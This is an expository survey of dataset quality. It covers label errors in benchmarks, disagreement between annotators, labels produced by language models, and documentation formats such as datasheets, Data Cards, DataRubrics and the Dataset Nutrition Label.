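Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. A program flagged every instance for which a trained model gave the label a much lower probability than another label. Five paid online workers then reviewed each flagged instance, or each one in a random sample for the two largest datasets, and confirmed about half of the flags. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels in a test set were wrong, with rates from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.1% in QuickDraw, a collection of doodles. Northcutt and colleagues released corrected versions of the test sets.

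These rates are minimums because nobody checked the instances that the program had not flagged. Northcutt and colleagues found errors in 5.8% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers use as a test set. In 2026, Volkov and colleagues went through all 50,000 and judged about 12% of the labels wrong. They also found that one label per image is often unsuitable, since a third of the images contain objects from several classes and 3.8% contain none. Most people would miss some of the errors. For example, the team learned that a "Saharan horned viper" was a sidewinder only after tracing the photograph to a biologist in Utah. Most researchers still report scores on the original labels from 2012.

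Test sets for language models also contain label errors. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) gives an example from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. One question asks for a biotic (living) factor that could affect population growth. The answer key gives the destruction of the ozone layer, but the right answer is a sudden fall in animal food. *Jais 3* (2026) cites an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors. It also reports its own audit of 69,168 questions from Arabic benchmarks, which removed 5.3% of them overall and between 0.6% and 18.2% of each benchmark.

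Errors spread when people build new tests from old ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces wrong answers in a multiple-choice mathematics test back to GSM8K, the set of school problems it was built from. In one question, the right answer, 240, is not among the options. Developers often make harder tests by keeping the instances that models get wrong, and *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) finds that this raises the share of wrong labels.

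An apparent error can also come from the grading. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes graders that accept "4" but reject "4.00". Auditors therefore have to distinguish a wrong label from a correct answer that the grader rejected.

Correcting labels often changes scores more than rankings. Northcutt and colleagues found that the order of models on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, another image set, stayed the same after correction. But larger models had learned more of the systematic errors, and did worse than smaller ones on the mislabelled images once the labels were corrected. In *From Small to Large* (2026), removing 125 suspect medical questions raised the accuracy of all 12 models by two to three percentage points and left their order almost unchanged.

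Label errors make small differences between leading models harder to trust. The best published score on RVL-CDIP is 98.8%, but about 3.8% of the pages have the wrong one of the 16 labels. A perfect classifier would therefore score no more than about 96%, so the best model must be reproducing some of the errors.

### A weak part of a well-documented dataset

An average can hide differences between languages as well as between document types. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, August 2026) separately audited the Hausa, Swahili and French parts of datasets used to teach or test models to handle harmful content. Only 6 of the 25 language parts came with their own agreement figure. The lowest was a kappa of 0.13, for the Kenyan part of XTREMESPEECH.

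*Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (Maronikolakis, Wisiorek et al., 2022) presents XTREMESPEECH, a dataset of 20,297 social media passages that fact-checkers in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya collected and labelled "derogatory", "exclusionary" or "dangerous". A data statement gives the annotators' gender, native languages and profession. The main text reports a kappa of 0.23 for agreement between annotators across the whole collection, and an appendix gives the figures by country.

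| Part of XTREMESPEECH | Observed agreement | Cohen's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 63.0% | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Brazil | 85.9% | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Germany | 68.2% | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| India | 39.6% | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Kenya | 58.1% | 0.13 | 0.21 |

Onuoha and colleagues credit the dataset's makers with reporting the Kenyan figure honestly, but a developer who relied on the overall figure would overestimate the agreement in three of the four countries. Brazil is an example of the rare-label effect. Annotators labelled 93% of its passages "derogatory", so they agreed most of the time but seldom agreed on which passages were worse than derogatory.

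The Kenyan figure is also weak evidence about Swahili, the language for which Onuoha and colleagues included it, because only 405 of the 5,181 Kenyan passages are purely in Swahili. The rest are in English or a mixture of the two.

### Disagreement as information

Low agreement can have causes other than annotator error. Onuoha and colleagues attribute the low agreement in XTREMESPEECH to its categories. They argue that if trained local annotators cannot agree on where "derogatory" ends and "exclusionary" begins, the line probably doesn't match a distinction they share. Maronikolakis and colleagues add that their task was unusually hard because the collection contains no harmless passages, which are easier to tell apart from the others.

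A single set of labels would have hidden a disagreement between two annotators in Kenya over whether the Kikuyu and Kalenjin are ethnic minorities. One considered them minorities because political arguments often set them against everyone else. The other did not, since both groups are large and held power. After discussing it, the team created a new label, "large ethnic groups", and the annotators went through every passage it might affect. It became the most common target label in the Kenyan data, with 2,273 passages.

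Majority voting can erase disagreements between annotators. If four annotators find a phrase harmless and the fifth, who belongs to the group it is about, finds it threatening, the published label will be "harmless". The make-up of the annotator group therefore affects the labels. Maronikolakis and colleagues cite a hate-speech dataset whose annotators were 82% white, and research that found such datasets disproportionately label African American English as hateful.

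The usual reply is to publish every annotator's label, along with the relevant facts about annotators that data statements are designed to record. Users can then see who disagreed and decide how to combine the labels, or train a model on all of them. Klie and colleagues also recommend publishing the individual labels for reproducibility.

This helps only if there are enough annotators. Both Kenyan annotators were men, so their labels cannot show how women in Kenya would judge the same passages. It is also hard to publish details about two people without identifying them. Adding annotators would expose more people to abuse, and Onuoha and colleagues accept this as a defensible reason for not measuring agreement. They point out that the languages with the fewest annotators are then the least verified.

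An individual label may reflect the annotator's opinion or a mistake. Showing some instances to the same annotator twice can help tell these apart. An annotator who changes a label without a reason was probably careless or unsure. If two annotators disagree but each gives the same label both times, the disagreement is more likely to reflect different views.

The DDS rule of one label per object suits railway signals. Equipment sets a signal's state, so if one annotator says red and another says yellow, at least one is wrong, and the railway may have a log of the correct state. The main difficulty is that when glare hides the lamp, annotators might all agree on the wrong colour, so the labelling guide needs an option such as "unreadable". One label fits less well when an image shows several objects, as a third of ImageNet's validation images do. It fits offensive speech worst, because no log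 records whether a passage is offensive and the answer may depend on the reader.

### Labels written by language models

Developers increasingly use language models as annotators. A model may give very consistent labels, but these can all be wrong in the same way. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found that models agreed with one another more than with human labels. Agreement among three models is therefore much weaker evidence that a label is correct than agreement among three independent people. In the same study, choosing the model with the best F1, a common accuracy score, did not reduce the bias.

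The direction of the bias depends on the model. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reviews research in which Flan-T5 and OPT-IML labelled too little text as abusive, while LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5 labelled too much. These models are several generations old, so the findings are a reason to test current models but don't show which way those models err. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) tested 17 models on hate speech in Bangla and found that small changes to the instructions changed the labels, and that larger models were not reliably better.

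In *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini was no better than a simple word-matching rule at detecting when two shop listings described the same product. It was clearly better at finding products listed under the wrong brand, with an F1 of 0.83 against 0.72, because it could use information about how brands relate to each other.

REC 32 requires a team to check an automatic labelling workflow. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) gives a practical way to do this, by comparing the model's labels with a sample of trusted ones and measuring the errors separately for each class. Average accuracy can hide a serious fault. If one signal in a thousand were violet, a model that labelled every signal "not violet" would be right on 99.9% of the images.

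Models can also help find human mistakes. On difficult ImageNet images where GPT-4o disagreed with the trained annotators, the annotators accepted or incorporated the model's answer in about half the cases. In *From Small to Large*, Claude Opus 5.5 audited the medical questions without seeing the other models' answers, and a second reviewer, instructed to defend the published answers, checked every objection. On 94 questions, no model gave the published answer, but at least eight of the 12 chose the same other answer. The audit upheld an objection to the published answer or the question itself in 59 of these and none in the other 35, so agreement among most of the models could not replace checking the questions.

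## Datasheets and the formats derived from them

Label audits produce facts that later users need, such as who the annotators were and how often they disagreed. The best-known format for recording these facts for users is the datasheet. Datasheets for electronic components inspired Gebru and colleagues, and both kinds aim to let people choose well without consulting the maker.

### Seven groups of questions

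A datasheet consists of written answers to fixed questions. The January 2020 version has 53 questions, plus a space for comments in each of its seven groups. The table gives one shortened question from each group, with answers from an example that Gebru and colleagues wrote for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a 2007 collection of 13,233 news photographs for research on face recognition.

| Group | Questions | Example | Answer for Labeled Faces in the Wild |
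|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 3 | Why did somebody make the dataset? | To study face recognition when nobody controls pose, lighting or focus |
| Composition | 16 | Which groups of people appear? | 77.5% male, 83.5% White |
| Collection | 13 | Did the people consent? | No, the photographs were already public |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | 3 | What happened to the raw data? | Software found the faces, and news captions supplied the names |
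| Uses | 5 | For which tasks is it unsuitable? | High-stakes tasks such as law enforcement |
| Distribution | 6 | Under what licence? | None, and newspapers own the copyright |
| Maintenance | 7 | Who hosts it? | The University of Massachusetts |

Gebru and colleagues ask a dataset's creators to answer the questions themselves, reading the whole list before collecting any data and then answering each group of questions when they reach the stage it covers. That way, a team sees the consent question while it can still ask people for permission, not after it has downloaded thousands of news photographs. The creators should also update the datasheet when the dataset changes, although Gebru and colleagues accept that constantly changing data need different questions, such as how many instances arrive per second instead of how many there are in total.

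Gebru and colleagues do not want software to fill in the answers, because they expect creators who write them themselves to think about their choices and perhaps change how they build the dataset. For similar reasons, they worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They also do not want anyone to treat the list as a checklist.

Gebru and colleagues refined the questions over about a year, partly by testing them with product teams at two large American technology companies. VentureBeat's *datasheets could be the solution to biased ai* (2018) lists the headings of the first draft, which included a separate group of questions on legal and ethical considerations. Product teams tended to avoid that group, so Gebru and colleagues moved its questions into the stages where they arise. On lawyers' advice, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and instead asked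 for relevant facts, such as whether anyone had notified the people in the data, so that engineers would not have to make legal judgements.

### What a user learns from an example

Suppose a school wants to recognise pupils at its gate and considers training a model on Labeled Faces in the Wild. The datasheet puts the share of people aged 20 or under at 1.57%, or roughly 200 photographs, so the school needs other data. The dataset also contains few faces seen from the side or above, because the detector used to find the faces often missed those angles. A camera mounted over the gate would capture many such faces.

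The school would still have some unanswered questions. The datasheet gives the shares of women (22.5%) and Black people (8.47%) separately, so the school couldn't work out from these figures how many of the photographs show Black women. This matters because the gender classifiers that Gebru and colleagues cite did worst on darker-skinned women.

The example also contains mistakes. One answer gives the number of people as 5,749, but a table gives 5,649. The lower figure is wrong, because the same table lists 1,680 people with two or more photographs and 4,069 with only one, which add up to 5,749. Another question asks about sensitive data, including racial origins and biometric data. The answer says the dataset contains nothing confidential because it came from news stories, but doesn't address the fact that the dataset is a collection of named faces. A program that checked only for empty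 fields would miss both problems.

Gebru and colleagues wrote datasheets for other people's datasets years after their release. Although they chose datasets with exemplary documentation, they had to write "Unknown" for whether the makers had conducted an ethical review or analysed the impact on the people shown. The makers could easily have answered both questions in 2007.

Their second example, a set of movie reviews from Cornell University, shows what a user can learn about labels. The makers labeled each review by its star rating. On a five-star scale, four or more stars meant "positive" and two or fewer meant "negative", and they discarded everything in between. The test therefore includes no lukewarm reviews, so a model that scores well on it will probably be less accurate on ordinary reviews.

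### Data statements and Data Cards

None of the 53 questions covers the language of a text, which users of language data need to know. Bender and Friedman's data statements record the language variety, the people who spoke or wrote it and the people who labelled the data. A developer can then see, for example, that a hate-speech dataset contains African American English but has no annotators who speak it. Data statements leave out most of what a datasheet covers about distribution and maintenance, so the two formats work best together. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) found in *Datasheets Aren't Enough* that recent papers still report annotators' backgrounds sparsely and inconsistently.

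Data Cards address a different problem, which is that few people can read a typical datasheet quickly. Pushkarna and colleagues developed the format at Google over two years, working with 12 teams to produce 22 cards. Outside readers told them that transparency documents were themselves opaque, with dense and technical language. When they asked 30 of the company's experts for examples of documentation, the experts could name clear examples of bad documentation but no exemplary ones.

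A Data Card covers 31 themes, including several that datasheets lack, such as definitions of technical terms and how models trained on the data performed. Each theme has questions at three levels of detail:

- **Telescopes** give an overview that works for any dataset, such as whether it contains sensitive attributes of people.
- **Periscopes** ask for details of this dataset, such as whether the makers collected each attribute on purpose.
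- **Microscopes** ask for reasons, such as why the makers included the attribute and how it might affect use.

The overview questions were the easiest to answer and the least useful. The questions about reasons were the hardest, because people had to explain what they had never written down, but the answers helped readers judge risks. Pushkarna and colleagues let software answer many of the middle questions, since a program can count instances more accurately than a person and would not have confused 5,749 with 5,649. This is a sensible amendment to the rule that people should write everything by hand, because counting rows prompts little reflection.

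Other researchers have adapted datasheets. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) cites Healthsheet, for medical datasets, and Open Datasheets, a machine-readable version.

Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, proposes four new questions about attacks such as poisoning, in which somebody manipulates the training data to change a model's behaviour. Creators would state under motivation whether the dataset's purpose makes it a more likely target, as with data for finance or policing. They would describe any protection against attacks under preprocessing, list known successful attacks and malicious access under uses, and cover security updates under maintenance.

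These questions would help a user who wants to know whether anyone has tampered with a popular dataset. But a public answer could also help an attacker, as Appel acknowledges, and the person writing the datasheet may not know the answer. Appel has not tested the questions, but suggests a trial in which some employees of an organisation would have to use them and others would not. Researchers would then attack both groups' systems and compare the results.

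### Do datasheets help the people who read them?

*Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) reports an experiment on datasheets, which also appeared as a separate paper in 2021. The 23 participants worked with machine learning or were learning to. Boyd asked each to plan a face-recognition system for a chain of jewellery shops that wanted to spot repeat offenders and "suspicious behavior". All received a written brief and 171 photographs, and 11, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. Participants had about 25 minutes and thought aloud as they worked.

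Boyd had planted several ethical problems. She had chosen the photographs so that 71% showed men and 89% showed white people, and the people in them may not have agreed to publication. The shoppers' privacy was also at stake, and the plan to detect suspicious behaviour risked punishing people who had done nothing wrong. After the session, Boyd asked increasingly direct questions, ending with whether the participant had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

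| When the participant first raised an ethical issue | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| While working, without prompting | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

Four of the seven participants in the datasheet group raised their first issue while reading the datasheet. The one participant who never raised an issue had not opened the datasheet.

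The result is encouraging but weak. If datasheets made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 15% of the time. The datasheet also stated that the photographs were mostly of white men and that their subjects might not have consented, so the experiment tested whether engineers notice a problem already described to them. It showed less about problems that a datasheet's author has missed or left out. The sessions took place in July 2020, when protests over the killing of George Floyd had put race and policing in the news, which may have made both groups more alert. Engineers at work may also be less willing to read a long document than the ten volunteers who opened this one.

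Users who look for documentation often find it lacking. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites interviews in which 45 practitioners from 28 organisations named documentation as one of the biggest challenges in putting machine learning into production. The interviewers concluded that documentation of public datasets is "never sufficient for model teams to understand the data".

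Good documentation can also go unread, and a datasheet helps only researchers who look for it. German Credit, a set of loan records, is one of the most popular datasets for research on algorithmic fairness. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) lists eight recent papers that used the borrowers' sex as a protected attribute, even though a 2019 report had already shown that nobody can reliably recover it from the data.

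### Do they help the people who write them?

One of Pushkarna and colleagues' case studies supports the hope that writing documentation makes people reflect. A team had labelled people in 30,000 images with their apparent gender and age range. While the team was preparing the data card, reviewers noticed that nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown" and could not tell whether this was acceptable. Their questions led to a discussion of when annotators should choose "unknown". High rates turned out to be fairly typical of such datasets, but the team had not explained this until it wrote the card.

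Other teams reflected less. Pushkarna and colleagues found that people often copied a finished card for a similar dataset and edited it, which spread errors from one card to the next. Some people deleted questions that seemed irrelevant or wrote "N/A" when they were unsure. Readers then cannot tell whether "N/A" means that the question does not apply or that the author could not answer it.

Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) asked 14 practitioners at one large technology company to answer the datasheet questions and interviewed them about the experience. The participants did not connect the questions with responsible AI, although that connection is the main reason for asking them. They also struggled to work out what someone unfamiliar with the dataset would need to know, and wanted documentation to fit their existing tools and be automated where possible. The sample is small, but the study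 is direct evidence that the questions do not prompt ethical reflection by themselves.

These findings suggest that reflection comes mainly from having to explain the dataset to somebody else. In the age-label case, outside reviewers asked a question the team had not thought to answer. Pushkarna and colleagues later had reviewers rate each card from "poor" to "outstanding" on accountability, usefulness, quality, consequences of use, and risks. Reviewers had to support each rating with evidence and suggest an improvement, and they found it easier to give useful advice this way.

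### The cost

Gebru and colleagues concede that datasheets always take time to write, though they don't estimate how much, and may expose an organisation to legal risk or reveal proprietary information. The ten datasheets examined in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* have 99 sentences on average, and the longest, for a set of chest X-rays, has 206. The team with the age labels needed a few days to prepare its card, even though it had already finished and thoroughly analysed the dataset.

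Datasheets take more work for people who document somebody else's data, because they have to find the answers first. Fabris and colleagues reviewed 558 papers on algorithmic fairness and found 226 datasets in use. They wrote a full datasheet and a nutrition label for each of the three most popular (Adult, COMPAS and German Credit), but decided that this would not scale to the rest. Even at an optimistic three working days per datasheet, one person would need almost three years to cover all 226.

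Fabris and colleagues wrote 226 short "data briefs". Each brief gives the dataset's purpose, its features (especially sensitive ones such as race), how it was labeled, the field the data come from and the fairness problems studied with it. They sent the briefs to dataset creators and other experts and incorporated corrections from 79 of them. A brief leaves out most of what a datasheet contains about consent, distribution and maintenance. But the collection lets a researcher compare datasets and find alternatives, which three excellent datasheets could not do. For old datasets whose makers have moved on, writing short descriptions of all of them is probably a better use of limited time than writing long descriptions of a few.

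Keeping a datasheet current also takes time. *Symphony* (2022), which presents interactive displays of data and models, points out that datasheets are separate from the data they describe, so someone has to update them by hand.

### Describing and measuring

Winata and colleagues object that a datasheet describes a dataset without measuring its quality. Its questions are open-ended and have no scoring rules, so two reviewers can judge the same answers differently. Their alternative, DataRubrics, is a set of ten dimensions on which a person or a language model rates the paper that introduces a dataset.

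| Dimension | What the rater records |
|---|---|
| Sources | Whether people or models produced the data, or the origin is unknown |
| Annotators | Experts, non-experts, an AI model or an automatic process |
| Novelty | Whether the data are new, translated, collected from elsewhere or adapted |
| Creation | How fully the paper documents the process |
| Task utility | What role the dataset plays in developing a model |
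| Annotation guidelines | Whether annotators had instructions, scoring rules and examples |
| Quality assurance | Who or what checked the data, if anyone did |
| Human languages | Which languages the data cover |
| Non-human languages | Formal or scientific notations, such as those for proteins |
| Code | Whether the code for building the dataset is public |

For most dimensions, the rater chooses from fixed categories and must give a reason and the place in the paper that supports it. Several categories can apply at once, for example if experts checked one part of the data and a model checked another. Winata and colleagues criticise conference checklists for their yes-or-no answers, but many of their own categories are also true-or-false. The improvement comes from using more precise categories and requiring evidence.

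Winata and colleagues say that datasheets cover only two of the ten dimensions, creation and utility. This seems too harsh, because Gebru and colleagues also ask how the data were acquired, who collected them and whether the processing software is available. Winata and colleagues list the headings from the 2018 draft.

Experts tried out the scheme by rating 100 papers submitted to the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track between 2022 and 2024. One expert rated each paper and another checked the ratings. Winata and colleagues also had a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, rate papers from several other conferences. They found that more papers each year described datasets generated by models. CVPR, a computer-vision conference that did not ask for datasheets, had the lowest share of papers reporting guidelines and quality checks.

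Two of the results count against the scheme. First, accepted and rejected NeurIPS papers reported guidelines about equally often. Winata and colleagues take this to mean that the conference's policy works even on papers it turns down. It could equally mean that reviewers ignored the matter, or that guidelines are a poor indicator of dataset quality. Second, when Winata and colleagues rechecked 100 of the human ratings with the model's help, 26 were wrong, although a second expert had already approved them. The raters often mistook human-written text for model-written text, and the model made similar mistakes. Ratings with this error rate are hard to use as measurements, though clearer papers would help.

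A more serious problem is that DataRubrics rates only what a paper reports and does not examine the data. For TACRED, for example, a check on a sample of the labels greatly underestimated how many were wrong. DataRubrics would still give such a paper credit for quality assurance. It measures documentation in more detail than a datasheet does, but users still have to inspect the instances and labels to know how good they are.

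Defenders of datasheets usually say that Gebru and colleagues meant them to prompt reflection and provide information, not to serve as a test. Winata and colleagues accept this but argue that reviewers now face too many submissions to rely on open-ended prose. Both points have merit because the two formats serve different readers. A reviewer with dozens of papers needs to see quickly whether anyone checked the labels. A developer choosing data for a system at a school gate needs to know whether the data includes children and side views, which none of the scale's ten dimensions covers. Winata and colleagues write that reviewers should judge a dataset by its intended purpose, but they cannot do this with a general scale unless it includes requirements specific to that purpose.

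*TEDI* (2025) takes a more modest approach, turning documentation into facts that researchers can count. Each of its 143 questions is worded to have a consistent, verifiable answer. The paper applies them to more than 100 datasets that combine several kinds of data, such as images and text, and concludes that many popular ones fall short of minimum ethical standards. This comparison would be very difficult with prose datasheets. As with DataRubrics, though, the quality of the answers depends on the quality of the documentation.

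### From datasheet to requirement

*From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* offers a way to connect a datasheet with a particular purpose. It examines how much of a datasheet fits the set forms in which engineers write requirements so that others can test them. The three researchers chose ten datasheets from papers that cite Gebru and colleagues, including the movie-review example, and judged 88% of the sentences relevant to requirements. The first author then rewrote those sentences in three established formats, and the other two checked samples of the results.

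EARS, the simplest format, has a few sentence patterns built around the word "shall". For example, the chest X-ray datasheet states that the dataset's makers excluded images containing protected health information. Written as a requirement, this becomes a rule that any such image shall be excluded, which a reviewer could check. EARS captured between 48% and 76% of the relevant information in each datasheet. Rupp's template, which also allows "should" and "may", captured between 53% and 80%.

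Much of the information these two formats lost was about limits and doubts. The makers of SA-1B, an image dataset, wrote that they believed it to be more representative, and rewriting this with "shall" turns the belief into a firm promise. The formats also have no natural place for a known weakness, such as a method that is not fully accurate. Volere, a longer template, captured everything because it has room for risks, dependencies and open issues as well as requirements. But 26% to 57% of each datasheet's relevant information ended up under the headings other than requirements, where it informs engineers but gives them nothing to test.

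The researchers looked for good examples, so an average datasheet would probably yield less. A requirement derived from a datasheet also describes what the dataset's makers say they did, so the dataset should meet it unless they made a mistake. Testing the requirement can catch errors in the datasheet and faults introduced by a later version of the data, but it cannot show that the data suit a new use.

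For that, users have to start from their own requirements and check them against the datasheet. If the school required at least half of the faces to belong to people under 20, the figure of 1.57% would quickly rule the dataset out. A datasheet is most useful as evidence for checking criteria that the user sets. Precise figures are therefore more useful than general assurances such as "diverse range of ages", which would not have told the school whether the dataset met its requirement.

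## The Dataset Nutrition Label

The Dataset Nutrition Label is a short standard display for developers who are choosing between several datasets and may not want to read a long datasheet for each one. Its designers met in 2018 at Assembly, a programme of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab, and built the first version in about four months. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *The “Dataset Nutrition Label Project” Tackles Dataset Health and Standards* (2019), they wanted to let people assess a dataset before training a model on it.

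The team became the Data Nutrition Project, a non-profit. Kasia Chmielinski, who leads it, recalls in Consumer Reports' *The Data Nutrition Project* that the comparison with food came up while the team was snacking. They realised they sometimes hesitated over food without a label, and wondered whether developers could learn to expect the same openness about data.

Holland and colleagues also surveyed people who work with data. In the survey, 74% said their organisations had no explicit best practices for analysing data before building a model, and 59% relied mainly on experience and teaching themselves. The survey was small and skewed towards private companies in America and Europe, so it is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

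### What food and privacy labels achieve

Holland and colleagues based their hopes for the Dataset Nutrition Label partly on research into the nutrition panel on food. In one survey they cite, more than 80% of consumers said they looked at the panel when deciding what to buy, and only 4% said they never used it. In another, five years after the labeling law passed, about a third of consumers had stopped buying some food because of what they read on the label.

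These are shoppers' own reports, and people may read a label without changing their diet. *Who regularly uses the nutrition facts label?* (Restrepo, 2025), written for the US Department of Agriculture, uses a national health survey to measure how regular use of the panel is associated with what people eat. This association can't show that the panel improves diets, because people who already eat carefully may be more likely to read it.

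A label's design also affects how well people understand it. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a front-of-package label that would rate saturated fat, sodium and added sugars as low, medium or high and give the percentage of the Daily Value. Lemmon, Grummon and colleagues (2026) compared it with alternatives in an online randomised trial. According to Nutrition Insight's *Study reveals "high in" nutrition label is more effective than US FDA*, about 13,000 people took part, and the FDA's design caused more misperceptions than labels that only stated what a food was "high in". Holland and colleagues had already noted that the Daily Value confused shoppers. Accurate figures can therefore guide people less well than a simple warning. The Data Nutrition Project reached roughly the same conclusion about its own label two years after Holland and colleagues' paper.

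The privacy label is a closer parallel, since no law required it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft condensed websites' privacy policies into a standard table. In user studies, people found information faster and more accurately with the table than with other formats, and enjoyed reading it more. Holland and colleagues report findings on reading and understanding, but not on whether anyone then chose a different website.

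### The seven modules of 2018

Holland and colleagues built the label from modules so that label makers could pick the ones that suited the data. Only the metadata module is compulsory. The table includes the team's ratings of how much human work each module takes and how much of the underlying data it reveals.

| Module | Contents | Human work | Data revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | File name, size, licence, dates, share of empty cells | High | Low |
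| Provenance | Source, contact details, version history | High | Low |
| Variables | A written description of each column | High | Medium |
| Statistics | Most and least frequent entries, minimum, maximum, mean, median | Low | Medium |
| Pair plots | How any two columns vary together | Low | High |
| Probabilistic model | Synthetic data drawn from an inferred statistical model | Medium | High |
| Ground-truth correlations | Links between a column and a trusted outside dataset | Medium | High |

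People have to write the metadata, provenance and variable descriptions, although software can fill in some fields and flag the rest. Software can also produce the statistics and pair plots. A person decides what to model or compare for the probabilistic model and the ground-truth correlations, and software does the calculations. A viewer then displays the label on a web page in the typeface and black-on-white layout of a food nutrition label.

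The prototype handled only tables, and the team limited its work to those with fewer than 10,000 rows. The software could have summarised FRSign's table listing the camera and time of each video sequence, but it could not have examined the images.

### Dollars for Docs

Holland and colleagues tried out the modules on Dollars for Docs, a database from the newsroom ProPublica that lists payments from drug and medical-device companies to American doctors and teaching hospitals between August 2013 and December 2015. They chose it because they wanted data about people, kept by an organisation that could answer questions.

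The statistics module showed that, in a subset of 500 rows, the most frequent product was the drug Xarelto and the least frequent was Aciphex. A developer could see at once that a model trained on these rows would have many examples of Xarelto and very few of Aciphex. The full database may not have the same skew, depending on how the 500 rows were picked, so a label based on a subset also needs to explain the sampling.

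The pair plots show how two columns that the user chooses relate to each other. In the plot of the recipient's state against the amount paid, California and New York stand out. Holland and colleagues expect a developer to adjust for population next, since large states have more doctors to pay.

The probabilistic module uses BayesDB, a program from MIT that infers a statistical model of the whole table and generates synthetic rows from it. The module can then estimate values for combinations with little data, such as payments for an uncommon drug in a small state. The model suggested that roughly the same few states would receive the most money for any drug, except that New Jersey would receive much more for Xarelto. These figures are inferences, not recorded payments. Holland and colleagues rate the module as highly subjective and say it requires a lot of expertise. They treat its output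 as a reason to investigate further.

The ground-truth module looks for links to facts that the dataset doesn't contain. It takes an outside dataset that the label's maker trusts, here the 2010 US census, and works in three steps:

1. Add up the payments in each zip code.
2. Look up each zip code's population in the census, including its racial make-up.
3. Calculate the Pearson correlation between the two, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely they follow a straight line.

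Payments were slightly higher in zip codes with more white residents and slightly lower in rural ones, and spending per person showed similar trends. A model that predicts payments from zip codes could therefore pick up differences related to race even though the table has no column for race.

The correlation needs careful reading because the census counts residents, while a payment to a teaching hospital is assigned to the hospital's zip code, wherever its patients live. A correlation can also miss patterns that don't follow a straight line. If three zip codes are 10%, 50% and 90% white and receive $100, $20 and $100 per person, the correlation is zero, although payments vary with the make-up of the area. The software also has to recognise the zip code column. Holland and colleagues give the example of a dataset that stores zip codes under the heading "geographic area", which a person would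 need to interpret.

### The change of course in 2020

After the launch, the team asked data scientists, product managers and dataset owners for feedback. Chmielinski and colleagues report that many wanted to deal with problems in their data but lacked the time, expertise or tools to find them. They also usually had a purpose in mind for a dataset and looked for problems that affected that purpose, so a single static label could not suit everyone. The Xarelto skew, for example, would be serious for somebody predicting payments for each drug but nearly irrelevant to somebody adding up what each hospital received.

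The second version, a web page with three panes, therefore starts from the user's purpose. The project's guide to the label lists nine badges in the overview pane, which cover the licence, the funder, quality review, ethical review, how often the data change, whether they come from one source or several, and whether they concern people, individuals or particular subpopulations.

In the second pane, the user picks a use case and then a specific prediction. For the 2018 skin images of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), one option is to diagnose a lesion from its image. The page then displays alerts relevant to that choice, coloured by whether a remedy is known. Missing data is red because nobody can restore it. A licence restriction is yellow because users can deal with it by following the licence. Green marks information that needs no remedy.

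One suggested use for a set of New York housing data was to predict the number of rent-stabilised flats in the city. Its label includes an alert that some of the counts are estimates, with instructions for finding them so that the user can remove them. Chmielinski compares such alerts to gluten or allergen warnings, which save a person with an allergy from searching a long list of ingredients for the same information.

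The third pane holds longer answers about the dataset's description, composition, provenance, collection and management. The team took many of these questions from datasheets.

Some of the new features are easy to misread. Colours show whether a problem has a remedy, not how serious it is, so a trivial gap that nobody can fill gets red and a restriction that rules out a company's whole project gets yellow. A "yes" for quality review means only that somebody reviewed the data, whatever the reviewer found. The licence badge offers only "commercial" and "non-commercial", so it has no option for the many datasets that have no licence.

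Alerts also depend on which uses the label's makers considered. They chose common uses with the dataset's owners and outside experts, and advise anyone with a different purpose to consult an expert. Chmielinski and colleagues accept that a label may miss harms from uses it doesn't list. A user in a hurry could easily take a lack of alerts to mean that the data are suitable.

The redesign also dropped most of the statistics, which had set the label apart from a datasheet. Anyone with the data could recalculate them, whereas the reliability of an alert depends on its author. Chmielinski and colleagues planned to bring the calculations back as extra modules, but five years later quantitative summaries were still on the project's list of work in progress.

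### The third version and a label for skin images

The Data Nutrition Project dates the third version of its label to 2022. According to Consumer Reports' *Data Nutrition Project*, the plan was to launch it in early 2023 with a test version of Label Maker, a web tool for creating labels. The new page shows basic facts about the label and the dataset beside a matrix of uses, including intended and high-risk ones, and a list of "inference risks", or ways the data could lead to wrong conclusions.

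*Improving dataset transparency in dermatologic Artificial Intelligence using a dataset nutrition label* (Li, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how people make a Dataset Nutrition Label. The team labelled SLICE-3D, a set of more than 400,000 images of skin lesions from seven dermatology centres. A machine photographs the patient's whole body and software crops out each lesion, so the images look more like smartphone photographs than the magnified images dermatologists take. A 2024 competition to tell cancerous from harmless lesions used the data and drew more than 79,000 submissions.

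Li and colleagues answered about 60 questions in Label Maker, using the dataset's published description, its page on the competition site Kaggle and messages to its curators. Two dermatologists who research AI then reviewed the draft label in online sessions, Li and colleagues revised it, and the Data Nutrition Project gave final approval.

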